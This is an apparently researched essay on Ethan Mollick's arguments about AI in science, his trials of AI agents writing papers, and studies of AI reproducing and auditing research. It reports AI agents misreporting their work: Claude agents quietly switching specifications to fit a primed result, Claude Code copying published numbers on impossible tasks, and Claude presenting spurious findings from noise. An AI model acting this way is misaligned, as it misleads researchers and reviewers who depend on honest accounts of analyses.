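# Ethan Mollick on AI in scientific research and academic publishing

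## Ethan Mollick and the argument of "Four Singularities for Research"

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how artificial intelligence affects work, entrepreneurship and education. His faculty page, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*, lists a doctorate from MIT, years of research on start-ups, and the co-directorship of Wharton's Generative AI Labs, which build AI prototypes and study their use. He has written two books on AI for general readers, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026), and writes a newsletter, One Useful Thing. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick says he drafts every post himself and asks an AI for comments only after finishing the draft.

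Mollick published his argument about science, *Four Singularities for Research*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing on 26 May 2024. He argues that AI is about to change academic research in four ways so profound that no one can picture the outcome, and that the publishing system will break down as a result.

In that system, researchers typically gather data, analyse them and write a manuscript. They may post it on a preprint server, a public archive that takes papers before anyone has reviewed them. Then they submit it to a journal or a conference, where an editor rejects the plainly unsuitable papers and sends the rest to a few researchers in the same field for peer review. These reviewers report on whether the work is sound and new, the authors answer their objections (often with further analysis), and the editor decides whether to publish. The process is slow, and some of Mollick's papers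 have taken nearly a decade from first work to publication. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, cite an estimate that peer review took over 100 million researcher hours in a single year. Peer review was also under strain before AI could have contributed much to the problem. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 960 in 2018 to 4,966 in 2023, and reviewers had finished with the 2023 batch before ChatGPT came out.

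### The slowdown premise

Mollick begins with a problem that AI did not cause. He writes that academics were publishing more and more, yet research was slowing in every field from agriculture to cancer, and the speed of innovation was halving every 13 years. The 13-year figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), where it measures something other than the speed of innovation.

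Bloom and colleagues, who are economists, split economic growth into two parts:

growth = research productivity × research effort

Effort is, roughly, the number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth that each unit of effort yields. It is this second quantity that fell, by an average of 5.3% a year in the United States between 1930 and 2015, and a fall of 5.3% a year cuts a quantity in half in about 13 years. Effort rose over the same period, and the two trends largely cancelled out. Suppose that 100 researchers produce growth of 2% a year:

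| | Start | After 13 years | After 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Growth per 100 researchers | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Growth | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Growth if there were still only 100 researchers | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Only the bottom row matches Mollick's sentence, and it assumes a constant number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so growth fell by a factor of less than two over about 70 years. Had innovation itself halved every 13 years, growth would now be about a fortieth of its 1930s rate. The difference is clearest in computer chips, where engineers kept doubling the density of transistors every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

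The "every field" part of the premise is better supported. Productivity falls on 20 of the 21 measures in the economists' summary, and the exception is one of two measures for cotton. But the measures cover crop yields, chips, new drugs, deaths from disease and company sales, so they provide little direct evidence about universities. The inference from them to a crisis in academia is Mollick's own.

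This misreading is common. *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the economists' paper to people outside the field, is devoted to it and concludes that ideas can get harder to find without stagnation following.

Mollick's argument survives the correction and is in one respect strengthened by it. If research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady, the supply of people to hire will run short at some point, and AI that can do research would be a new source of effort. But the equation includes ideas, not papers, so a flood of manuscripts with nothing new in them would add to effort without raising growth. A reader made much the same complaint in the replies on One Useful Thing, saying that too many papers are already noise and that producing more is an odd solution.

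### Writing and reviewing

Mollick builds on this premise by describing four "narrow singularities". He defines a narrow singularity as a future point at which AI has changed one field so much that we cannot fully imagine what comes after. He starts with how academics write and publish.

Authors use large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, to write faster, so journals built for a slow pace receive more papers. Mollick adds that this confuses the signals reviewers look for. He does not explain how, but the reasoning is probably that a clear, well-organised paper used to take skill and weeks of work, so a reviewer could treat it as a rough sign that the authors had been careful elsewhere too. Economists call this a costly signal, one that is informative because it takes effort to produce. When a model can write the same prose in a minute, a reviewer can infer very little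 from good writing. Mollick does not think the help is bad in itself. Plenty of good scientists write poorly, and he points to a small study in which introductions by models of GPT-4's class (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time) were as good as human ones.

Reviewers use AI as well. Mollick reports that AIs had "written" up to 17% of the review text at one large AI conference. The figure comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) and should be read with some caution.

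They did not try to catch individual reviewers, since detectors do that badly. They estimated a share for a whole conference. They took reviews written before ChatGPT existed, had a model write reviews of the same papers, and counted how often each adjective turned up in the sentences of each set. ("Meticulous" became almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR review after ChatGPT's release.) They then treated a new batch of reviews as a mixture,

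(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the pattern of human writing, Q the pattern of AI writing and α the share of AI text, and looked for the α that made the adjectives actually observed most likely. On test batches with a known share of AI text, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

The result was 16.9% of sentences at EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference whose reviewers had more reason than most to try such tools early. The figure was 10.6% at ICLR 2024, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023 and 6.5% at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference. Reviews in 15 journals of the *Nature* group showed no sign of a rise. Mollick's "up to" is therefore justified, but "written" is too strong. The method detects text that AI has substantially modified, which includes reviews that ChatGPT expanded from a reviewer's bullet points. Liang and colleagues say they do not believe many reviewers had AI write whole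 reviews. Their less-quoted findings are arguably more worrying. The AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and among reviewers who took less part in the later discussion with authors.

Mollick's other headline number points the opposite way. In the 2023 study of AI feedback mentioned above, 82.4% of scientists found GPT-4's comments more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. The researchers had built a system that read a paper and returned comments on it, and 308 people in AI and computational biology volunteered to try it on their own work. The 82.4% is the sum of three answers:

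- 41.9% found the comments less helpful than many human reviews but more helpful than some.
- 20.1% found them about as helpful.
- 20.4% found them more helpful.

Half of the people counted in the headline figure thought GPT-4 was worse than many human reviewers. The participants had also chosen to take part, which probably tilts the sample towards people who like AI.

The same work also measured the overlap in criticisms, a firmer result because it does not depend on anyone's opinion. About 31% of the points that GPT-4 raised about papers in *Nature*-group journals matched a point from a given human reviewer, and two human reviewers matched each other about 29% of the time. When the researchers swapped the comments between papers, the match fell to 0.43%, so the comments were specific to each paper. GPT-4 was, however, more than ten times less likely than a human to comment on whether the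 work was new. This matters a great deal to an editor deciding what to publish, but hardly at all to an author polishing a draft. The results, though good for 2023, concern GPT-4's use by authors.

One of Mollick's readers described a case in which AI review worked well. The reader was reviewing a manufacturer-funded trial of a health device and ran the review past a language model. The output included a mild comment about a discrepancy between the two groups. The treatment group had been told exactly how long and how often to use the device, while the control group got a simpler product with no instructions, which was enough to invalidate the trial's conclusions. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why Mollick does not want to dismiss AI review even though he worries about it.

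Mollick worries about a loop in which AI writes papers, reviews them and summarises them for any remaining readers. He says AI reviewers prefer papers written by AI. He concludes that "the system is going to break," even before AI starts doing the analysis too, including p-hacking (trying many analyses of one dataset and reporting those that come out significant).

### Simulated people and automated chemistry

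The second change Mollick describes is in how research gets done, and much of it is mundane. He gave Google's Gemini Pro the 20 papers and books he had written before 2022, over a thousand pages, and it found themes and pulled out quotations with only minor errors. Researchers who cannot program can now do text analysis by asking for it in plain English. The evidence on simulated human subjects is more surprising.

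In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai reran several classic experiments with language models in place of people. One was Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a stranger (in fact an actor) electric shocks that rise in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The model received a written record of the session so far, with the participant identified only by a title and surname, and continued the story. The researchers then used a second prompt to classify the character's response as a shock or a refusal. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 people (65%) in Milgram's study. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

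The obvious objection is that the model's training data included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new obedience scenario to avoid the problem. They found a different flaw when they asked simulated people general-knowledge questions. Real people's guesses vary, but most of the people simulated by the most heavily trained models gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

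Mollick also mentions personality results "across 50 countries". *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), an experiment of this type, covered two, the United States and South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced the differences between them on all five of the standard personality traits, but its ratings were too high and varied less than those of real people. This is a milder form of the aluminium problem, in that the simulated participants are too alike. Simulation may still be useful for trying out a study before paying for participants. But reproducing famous results does not show that a model can predict unknown ones, which are what a researcher wants. Mollick says that such simulations need careful interpretation.

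The last step in this part of the argument is AI that carries out research on its own. Such a system, called an AI agent, is given a goal, plans its own steps, and uses tools such as code and web search to reach it. Mollick's most ambitious example is from chemistry. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, called Coscientist. GPT-4 acts as its central planner and has four commands: search the web, run code, look up technical manuals, and run an experiment.

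In the main test, the chemists asked Coscientist to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, and supplied a robot that moves liquids between small wells. Coscientist looked up the reactions, with about half the pages it retrieved coming from Wikipedia. It then chose suitable ingredients from those available, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because it called a function of the heating module by the wrong name. Coscientist found the correct name in the manual, fixed the program and ran it again. Chemical analysis detected the target product of both reactions.

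People still carried the plates between machines, but no human made any of the decisions. In 2024, this was strong evidence that a general language model could turn a plain request into a working experiment and recover from its own mistake. But the reactions were textbook ones, so the work did not show that the system could find anything chemists did not already know.

### Readers and subjects

The second half of the essay offers less evidence. Mollick's third change concerns what research means to people outside its field. He believes that much academic work has practical value that even its authors miss, and that AI can translate it for the public and for researchers in other disciplines. It can also review large literatures, find links between distant papers and locate errors and gaps. His demonstration is a small chatbot that explains why a paper might matter to the person asking. He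 tried it on one of his own papers and thought it did an excellent job. This was a single trial that he judged himself, though as the paper's author he was well placed to spot mistakes.

The fourth change is in what is worth studying, with AI itself as the new subject. Nobody, including the companies that build AI models, fully knows what the models do well or badly. Mollick and his co-authors gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced markedly better results. On a task chosen because it lay just outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The team called this uneven boundary the jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally hard can fall on either side of it. Mollick argues that if AI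 is going to affect most of the economy, people from many disciplines should be mapping the frontier, and that too few are. This is a reasonable case for a research programme, but it is harder to see the change as a singularity, a point beyond which the future of research becomes unimaginable.

### What "singularity" adds

The singularity ordinarily means the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and everything changes. *How Might AI Shape the Future of Work?* (Stull, 2025) describes the version that technologists tend to predict, which is explosive growth as AI replaces people. Mollick's narrow singularity is a change too unpredictable to plan for. If AI merely halved the time it takes to write a paper, editors could estimate the extra submissions and recruit reviewers to match. In a narrow singularity, they couldn't plan this way because nobody would know what a paper or a review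 would be for by then.

By that standard, the word "singularity" fits some of his four changes better than others. It suits automated research well, because if agents come to choose the questions as well as run the experiments, it is hard to say what a scientist's job becomes. It suits publishing only in part, since Mollick is sure that the current system will break but unsure what will replace it. For readers and subjects, "large change" would have been enough. He also gives no date or test for when a field has passed a singularity, so nobody could show that he was wrong to say it had. His most substantive remark is that each change could restart innovation or derail it further. He admits there that he does not know even the direction of the effect, which is a greater uncertainty than not knowing its size.

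The four singularities are connected. Mollick acknowledges this in passing when he hopes AI will help researchers handle "the flood of research Singularities 1 and 2 have unleashed". Faster writing and automated research produce more papers, which people or AI then have to sort and explain. The fourth singularity affects the other three, because deciding how far to trust AI as an author, reviewer or guide to the literature requires studying how reliable it is.

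If the four singularities form a chain, the slowest step sets the pace, and if that step is review, faster writing only lengthens the queue. One of Mollick's readers, who works with science start-ups from inside a business school, doubted that writing had ever been the slow step. The reader had followed a team for ten years as it worked on getting treatment past the blood-brain barrier to children with rare cancers, and the time had gone on grants and on getting the science right. In a laboratory science like that one, AI that drafts papers speeds up a stage that wasn't causing the delay, but in a field where the data are already on a server and the analysis is code, AI might speed up nearly everything except review. Mollick allows for this in a caveat to the essay, warning fellow academics that fields vary widely and that perhaps none of it will apply to theirs.

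## Mollick's trials of AI agents that write research papers

Much research in management, Mollick's field, is statistical analysis of data that researchers already have, so an AI agent with access to the data can in principle do all the work, from choosing a question to formatting the manuscript. In September 2025, Mollick had an AI reproduce a published paper's findings. Since then he has asked AI for new papers and has reported on three.

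### The three papers

The first trial came in November 2025, when Google released its Gemini 3 model. In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (2025), Mollick describes giving the model a folder of his decade-old research on crowdfunding, in which a project raises money from many small backers through a site such as Kickstarter. The folder was a mess of obsolete data formats and files with names like "project_final_seriously_this_time_done.xls". Gemini worked out the structure, recovered some corrupted data and cleaned up the rest.

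Mollick then told Gemini to "write an original paper using this data" on a theoretical topic that mattered to entrepreneurship or business strategy in general, but he did not suggest a topic. Gemini chose to examine whether unusual products raise more money. It devised its own measure of how unusual each product was, writing code that compared each project's description with the others. After a couple of vague requests to make the paper better, it had produced 14 pages. Mollick was most impressed by the choice of question, which he calls one of the hardest things to teach.

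He judged the paper comparable to the work of a competent graduate student, with similar faults. Some of the statistics needed more work and some of the theorising went beyond the evidence. The paper improved a great deal when he gave the kind of loose advice he gives students, such as covering earlier crowdfunding research more fully.

In April 2026 he tried again with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to which he had early access. *Sign of the future* describes the trial. He used Codex, an application that lets a model work with the files on a computer and run code, and gave it hundreds of anonymised crowdfunding files that he had never written up. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more capable version, commented on the draft, and he fed the comments back to Codex. The paper took four prompts, and he did not edit the text.

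This time the works in the literature review all existed and the statistics were real. But Mollick found the hypothesis "not that interesting", and the sophisticated methods had not removed the usual doubts about causation, which are hard to avoid in crowdfunding data. If campaigns with videos raise more money, the videos may have helped, or founders who make videos may be better at running a campaign in other ways. Mollick would still have been very happy with the paper as a second-year PhD project.

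The third trial, in June 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Fable. From one prompt and one piece of feedback, Fable wrote what Mollick called the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. He wrote only that one sentence about the paper, and much more about a piece of research software.

Social scientists often have to turn messy answers into categories or scores, for example to rate how innovative an idea is or classify why people liked a book. The usual method is to have several people judge each answer and check statistically how well they agree. AI could do the judging, but only if researchers know how its judgments differ from human ones. If a model labels 40% of ideas innovative and trained raters label only 25% of the same ideas that way, a study that relies on the model alone will overstate innovation.

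Mollick asked Fable to solve this problem. It wrote a 19-page design document, then worked for nine and a half hours on a program it named Concord. The program takes in several datasets, calibrates AI judgments against human ones and analyses the results. Mollick spotted errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for, and had Fable correct them. He says researchers had needed such software for years but nobody could profit from writing it. Concord is probably the most useful product of the three trials, since other researchers can adapt its code. They should test it first, because Mollick spent only an hour with it and expects it still has bugs.

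### From invented facts to dull questions

Over the three trials, Mollick's complaints shifted from facts to judgment. His 2024 essay warned that models tended to make things up. By November 2025 he was criticising the choice of statistical methods, and by April 2026 his main complaint was about the research question.

A statistical geneticist got much the same results in a similar trial, described in *Thoughts on AI in academia*. The geneticist gave nine projects suitable for a new PhD student to both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models took about 15 minutes per project. All 18 results would have been impressive from a student after a month or two of full-time work, and none contained an egregious hallucination. But the models kept choosing simple methods, and only two results used an effective approach that the geneticist had not thought of.

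The geneticist also read the models' working logs, which may explain why the invented facts are disappearing. The models still made a lot of mistakes, some of them elementary, such as repeatedly using an option that a common program does not have. When a command failed, they tried something else. An agent can catch many of its own errors by running code and checking whether it works, but this does not help it detect a dull question, because the code for one still runs.

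By the same reasoning, errors that don't make anything fail should survive. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots and found that the agents removed almost all of the errors in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong number. The trend Mollick reports therefore covers only the faults he noticed. A wrong number in a table can look fine even to an expert, and he does not describe how he checked the numbers.

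### One judge and no comparison

Mollick was the only judge of these papers, and he knew that an AI had written them. He never gave people the same task, so he based his comparison with a second-year student on his experience of students. In a better test, several second-year students would get the same folder, and other professors would rank their papers and the AI's without knowing who wrote which.

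He also chose which trials to publish. He reports failures too, including GPT-5.5's flat fiction, but posts about a new model tend to favour examples that show what is new. He had early access and wrote around release day, so he had little time for slow checks and most readers could not yet try the model themselves. He says that he takes no money from AI companies and that OpenAI did not see the GPT-5.5 post in advance.

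*Gemini 3 Pro Is Here?!*, a reply in another newsletter, criticises the Gemini trial for lacking a baseline. Mollick had rated Gemini 2.5 Pro the weakest of the major models only a week earlier, but he did not give it the same files, so nobody knows how much of the 14-page paper was due to the new model. The reply also criticises a contradiction on the paper's first page. The title refers to a "Distinctiveness Trade-off", but the abstract concludes that distinctiveness is "a premium rather than a trade-off". Gemini identified the contradiction when the critic showed it the title and abstract.

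An attentive student would have caught the mismatch between the title and the result before handing the paper in. According to the abstract, Gemini predicted that moderately unusual products would do best, found in over 30,000 Kickstarter campaigns that more unusual products raised more, and reported that the prediction had failed. This is mildly reassuring, because an author trying to look clever would have rewritten the prediction to fit the data. The title is probably left over from the original prediction.

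The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich compares AI papers with human ones in its Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project. *Following the crowd literature support and the capabilities of autonomous research agents* (Zampa, 2026) describes how the project's agents write papers on economic policy that compete in a tournament against human-written work. By early March 2026 the AI papers were winning between 4.7% and 7.6% of their matches, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' digest of a newsletter by the economist Scott Cunningham. This result is compatible with Mollick's verdict, because a paper can be good for a second-year student and still lose to most finished work by experienced economists. The matches also predate GPT-5.5 and Fable.

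### P-hacking

A paper can have real references and correct arithmetic and still be worthless if its main result comes from p-hacking. Researchers commonly call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

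1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. A researcher who runs all 20 and writes up only the one that worked has p-hacked, and readers may have no way to tell the paper from one based on a single planned test. Tests on the same dataset usually overlap, which tends to lower the figure, but an agent can easily run far more than 20.

Mollick had warned of this danger in his 2024 essay in One Useful Thing. For it, he built a small chatbot that generated and tested hypotheses about any dataset, and he wrote that it could end up "tirelessly p-hacking a dataset". Two years later he asked GPT-5.5 to do much the same, generating a new hypothesis "that might be interesting" and testing it with files it already had. He does not say how many hypotheses the model tried first, which is what a reader most needs to know.

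In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, and Claude returned spurious findings with a plausible explanation for each.

Fable's paper apparently included a pre-registration, which states the hypotheses and planned tests before the analysis begins. One of Mollick's readers had GPT-5.5 Pro review the paper. The review praised the pre-registration language but recommended major revisions, mainly because "the strongest claims are not the registered ones" and several central concepts were fragile. This is an AI's opinion, and the reader who shared it had not read the whole paper. If the review is right, the pre-registration was only a partial safeguard, because the headline findings came from outside the plan.

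Cunningham looked for p-hacking in a much larger set of papers. In March 2026 he collected all 651 papers from APE, which agents had written with "no human guidance" (*Claude Code 35*, Digital Humanities Now, 2026). His test used the t-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result usually becomes significant at the 5% level when t passes about 2, so p-hacking should leave a pile of results near that point. Cunningham found one, with a bunching ratio of 1.52 (a ratio near 1 means no pile), and announced that the agents were p-hacking.

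Three days later he withdrew the claim. A reader's question had made him realise that he had calculated t from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. If a table gives an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2. But the unrounded effect could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Rounding small numbers makes many such ratios exactly 2. When Cunningham dropped those cases, the bunching ratio fell to 1.02, according to Personal Learnings.

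The same problem had affected research on human authors. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Data and Code for: Methods Matter*, adjusted for rounding in an earlier study of p-hacking by economists. The correction removed the evidence of p-hacking in papers that use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. APE's agents use this method most.

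The corrected analysis therefore shows no sign of p-hacking in the 651 papers. In a post that Personal Learnings reproduces, Cunningham likewise describes APE's agents as cautious writers who are honest about what they find. But the test can only detect a pile-up near the threshold, and another of his experiments suggests what it might miss. He gave 300 Claude agents data on minimum wages and employment, and primed some of them to expect a negative effect. Those agents quietly switched to a different statistical model, extended the period to include federal increases, and measured the minimum wage as an amount instead of a yes-or-no change. Their estimates became more negative, and they stated them more confidently. Cunningham found the abandoned analyses in Claude's session logs, which a journal's reviewers would not normally see.

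Mollick did not tell his agents which answer he wanted, so this experiment may overstate the danger in his trials. But "interesting" is also a hint, because a finding of no effect rarely counts as interesting. A simple safeguard would be to let the agent search freely, then test its chosen result on data withheld from it. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, builds this step into the agent's workflow. Mollick could have withheld half of the Kickstarter campaigns and checked whether Gemini's finding held there.

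### Manager, patron, conjurer

The trials have repeatedly changed Mollick's view of what is left for the researcher to do. In November 2025 he saw himself as a manager. The agents showed him their plans and asked for approval, and he suggested changes. He concluded that people were moving from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work.

By June 2026, even "directing" seemed too strong a word for Mollick's role. Fable briefed other agents, made hundreds of small choices and returned a finished product. Mollick could not see most of those choices, let alone influence them. He compared himself to a patron who pays an artist and judges the result: "I no longer steer; I commission." He suspected that better interfaces would not reverse this, because a more capable model leaves a person less to do.

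In his book *Co-Existence*, Mollick describes a related figure, the conjurer, who summons AI agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) contrasts the conjurer with the centaur and the cyborg from his previous book. A centaur divides the work with AI, while a cyborg blends human and AI work throughout. He calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that people lose control over what the AI does to get its results. That loss is serious in science because a reviewer has to know how a result was produced, whereas a company can often judge a finished product by whether it works. The evidence of p-hacking, for example, lies in the analyses left out of the manuscript.

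On 1 October 2026, shortly before the book came out, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had got "something fairly large wrong". He had expected that people would have to design how groups of agents work together, much as founders design a company, but agents had learned to organise themselves. His main example was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it could. Mollick was struck by how little human coordination they needed. By his account, OpenAI divided the agents into groups, redirected the effort once and used Codex to share good ideas among the groups.

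His numbers match those in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Its agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem and produced the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

But people did more than Mollick's summary suggests. OpenAI's researchers picked the problems and had some groups of agents try to prove that flows always stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown. They also set some easier problems, including a version of the question for fluids without viscosity. When nearly 100 agents solved that version, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the solution as a starting point.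 They upgraded the agents to a newer version of the model partway through and encouraged groups to try different approaches. The group that succeeded had received ideas that the researchers, using Codex, had gathered from the other groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

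So Mollick is right about the organisation within each group, which no human manager could have handled at 2.7 million messages. But people still decided where to put the effort and recognised that a side result had changed the odds, and such judgments are a large part of what managers do. A smaller example of his own also suggests that human direction matters. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for a post, but thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

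The Navier–Stokes agents also had two advantages over agents writing a management paper. Mathematicians had long agreed that the question was important, and Lean could confirm the answer. Mollick's crowdfunding agents had to find their own question, and no program could check whether it was interesting.

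## Tests of AI that reproduces, synthesises and reviews research

Checking a published paper is easier for an AI agent than writing a new one, because someone has already chosen the question and there is an answer to compare with. Mollick tried this two months before he asked Gemini for an original paper. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (2025), he describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, the text of an economics paper that reported several experiments, along with its archive of data and code. He told it to replicate the findings and, in a second prompt, to include the more complex statistics.

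Claude sorted through the files, translated the code from Stata (a statistics package popular with economists) into Python, checked the findings and reported that they held up. Mollick spot-checked the results and had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro repeat the work, and both checks matched Claude's results. Tests on several other papers went about as well, though some archives were too large or had problems with their data. He concluded that AI could now check published papers in large numbers, and that this could partly resolve the replication crisis, the discovery in several fields that important results did not hold up when other researchers tested them.

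### Reproduction and replication

Some readers objected that Mollick had confused reproduction with replication. Reproduction means getting a published result again from the study's original data. Replication means running the study again with new data, and the replication crisis came from failures to do this successfully. A psychologist who doubts a questionnaire result needs answers from new people, which reanalysing the original data can't provide. Mollick says in a footnote that fields use the terms differently, and that Claude worked with existing data but also applied new statistical approaches to it. The footnote is accurate, but it doesn't answer the objection to his claim about the crisis.

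Reproduction can expose a coding mistake or a mistyped number, but not a fluke in the data. A p-hacked result, for instance, will still reproduce.

In a very large reproduction project run by human researchers, Brodeur et al. (2026) could recompute more than 85% of published claims. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. So even a perfect AI reproducer would find fault with only a minority of such papers, and many of those it passed could still fail when tested on new data.

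AI can sometimes replicate findings too. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) cites a study in which Muravyev had a language model rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimate 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. This works because financial markets produce new data whether or not anyone is studying them, whereas a psychology experiment requires someone to recruit participants. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* concludes that plausible papers will multiply as AI improves, while direct replication will grow only as fast as data collection, so the number of cited but unreplicated claims will keep growing.

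### Success rates and causes of failure

Mollick tried a handful of papers, while Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They kept a result only if the original code gave the same answer three times when they ran it by hand, so that any failure could be attributed to the agent. Ten tasks were deliberately impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Each agent attempted every task three times, first with only the data and code and then with the published paper as well.

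| Correct answers | Claude Code | Claude Code with the paper | Codex | Codex with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Papers with every task right | 78.0% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

Many of Codex's failures had mundane causes, such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer, and it gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks. Claude Code fixed every such problem. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results, since both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended.

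The bottom row is the worrying one because, once Claude Code could read the paper, it tended to copy the published number when it should have reported that the calculation was impossible. There were only ten such tasks, so the exact percentage means little, but the result matters for Mollick's test because he had also given Claude the paper. His spot checks gave some protection, since a copied number has no calculation behind it. GPT-5 Pro's agreement gave less if it also had the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to a prompt could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result. One of Mollick's readers had asked whether telling an AI to replicate a paper might do this.

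In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could reproduce 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. One model wrote out each paper's methods without the numbers. An agent then had to write the analysis from scratch and fill in blank versions of the tables. It could not see the paper, its results or its code, so it could not copy them. The best system, which used GPT-5.4, got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, but it reproduced only a little over a fifth of the tables almost perfectly.

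The papers themselves were the largest source of error. One paper omitted the codes its data used for political parties, so an agent guessed that Democrats were 100, while another correctly guessed 200. Missing data caused further failures, and the strongest agents made relatively few mistakes of their own. A failed reproduction can therefore show an author which step the methods section left out.

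These results support Mollick's narrower claim that AI can reproduce published work at scale. However, apart from the ten impossible tasks, both teams chose papers whose results were known to be reproducible. We therefore learn little from them about how well an agent spots bad papers, and finding those is the main reason to check papers. In 2025, a reader asked Mollick why nobody was running agents on tens of thousands of papers to find the ones with problems.

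### The audit of Saez and Zucman

By September 2026 people were doing roughly that. Schwartz and colleagues ran their workflow on 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. With so many articles flagged, the hard part is working out which discrepancies matter.

The difficulty became public in late October, when the economist Tyler Cowen promoted an anonymous audit called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Saez and Zucman are Berkeley economists who study inequality and the taxation of wealth. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separately audited 138 of their papers, and a third agent tried to refute each finding and discarded those it refuted. The audit listed 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number, and found at least one serious problem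 in 69% of the papers. In a post with the same title, Cowen (2026) called for "a radical revaluation" of the work.

Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and replied that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years, using public code and data. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the auditor had shared neither. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is otherwise hopeful about cheap replication, thought this was reason enough to ignore the audit.

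Pielke's rule seems right for the totals but too strict for some of the individual findings, which anyone can check. One finding concerns a proposed British tax that would top up what the very rich pay to 2% of their wealth each year. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth over £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, but the study it cites uses 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. With that figure, the tax would raise about £8 billion a year instead of £10 billion. A reader with both papers could settle this in an afternoon, regardless of who raised it.

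The totals are much harder to interpret because nobody ran the same audit on other economists. In the closest comparison, described in an article quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine used AI models to check 100 randomly chosen papers from the top five economics journals, and a human looked over the serious errors. They found 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, against 15 per paper for Saez and Zucman. But only one paper in ten had a grave error. Saez and Zucman therefore look unusually careful by total issues but unusually careless by serious errors, probably because the two checks used different thresholds for what to report and what to call serious.

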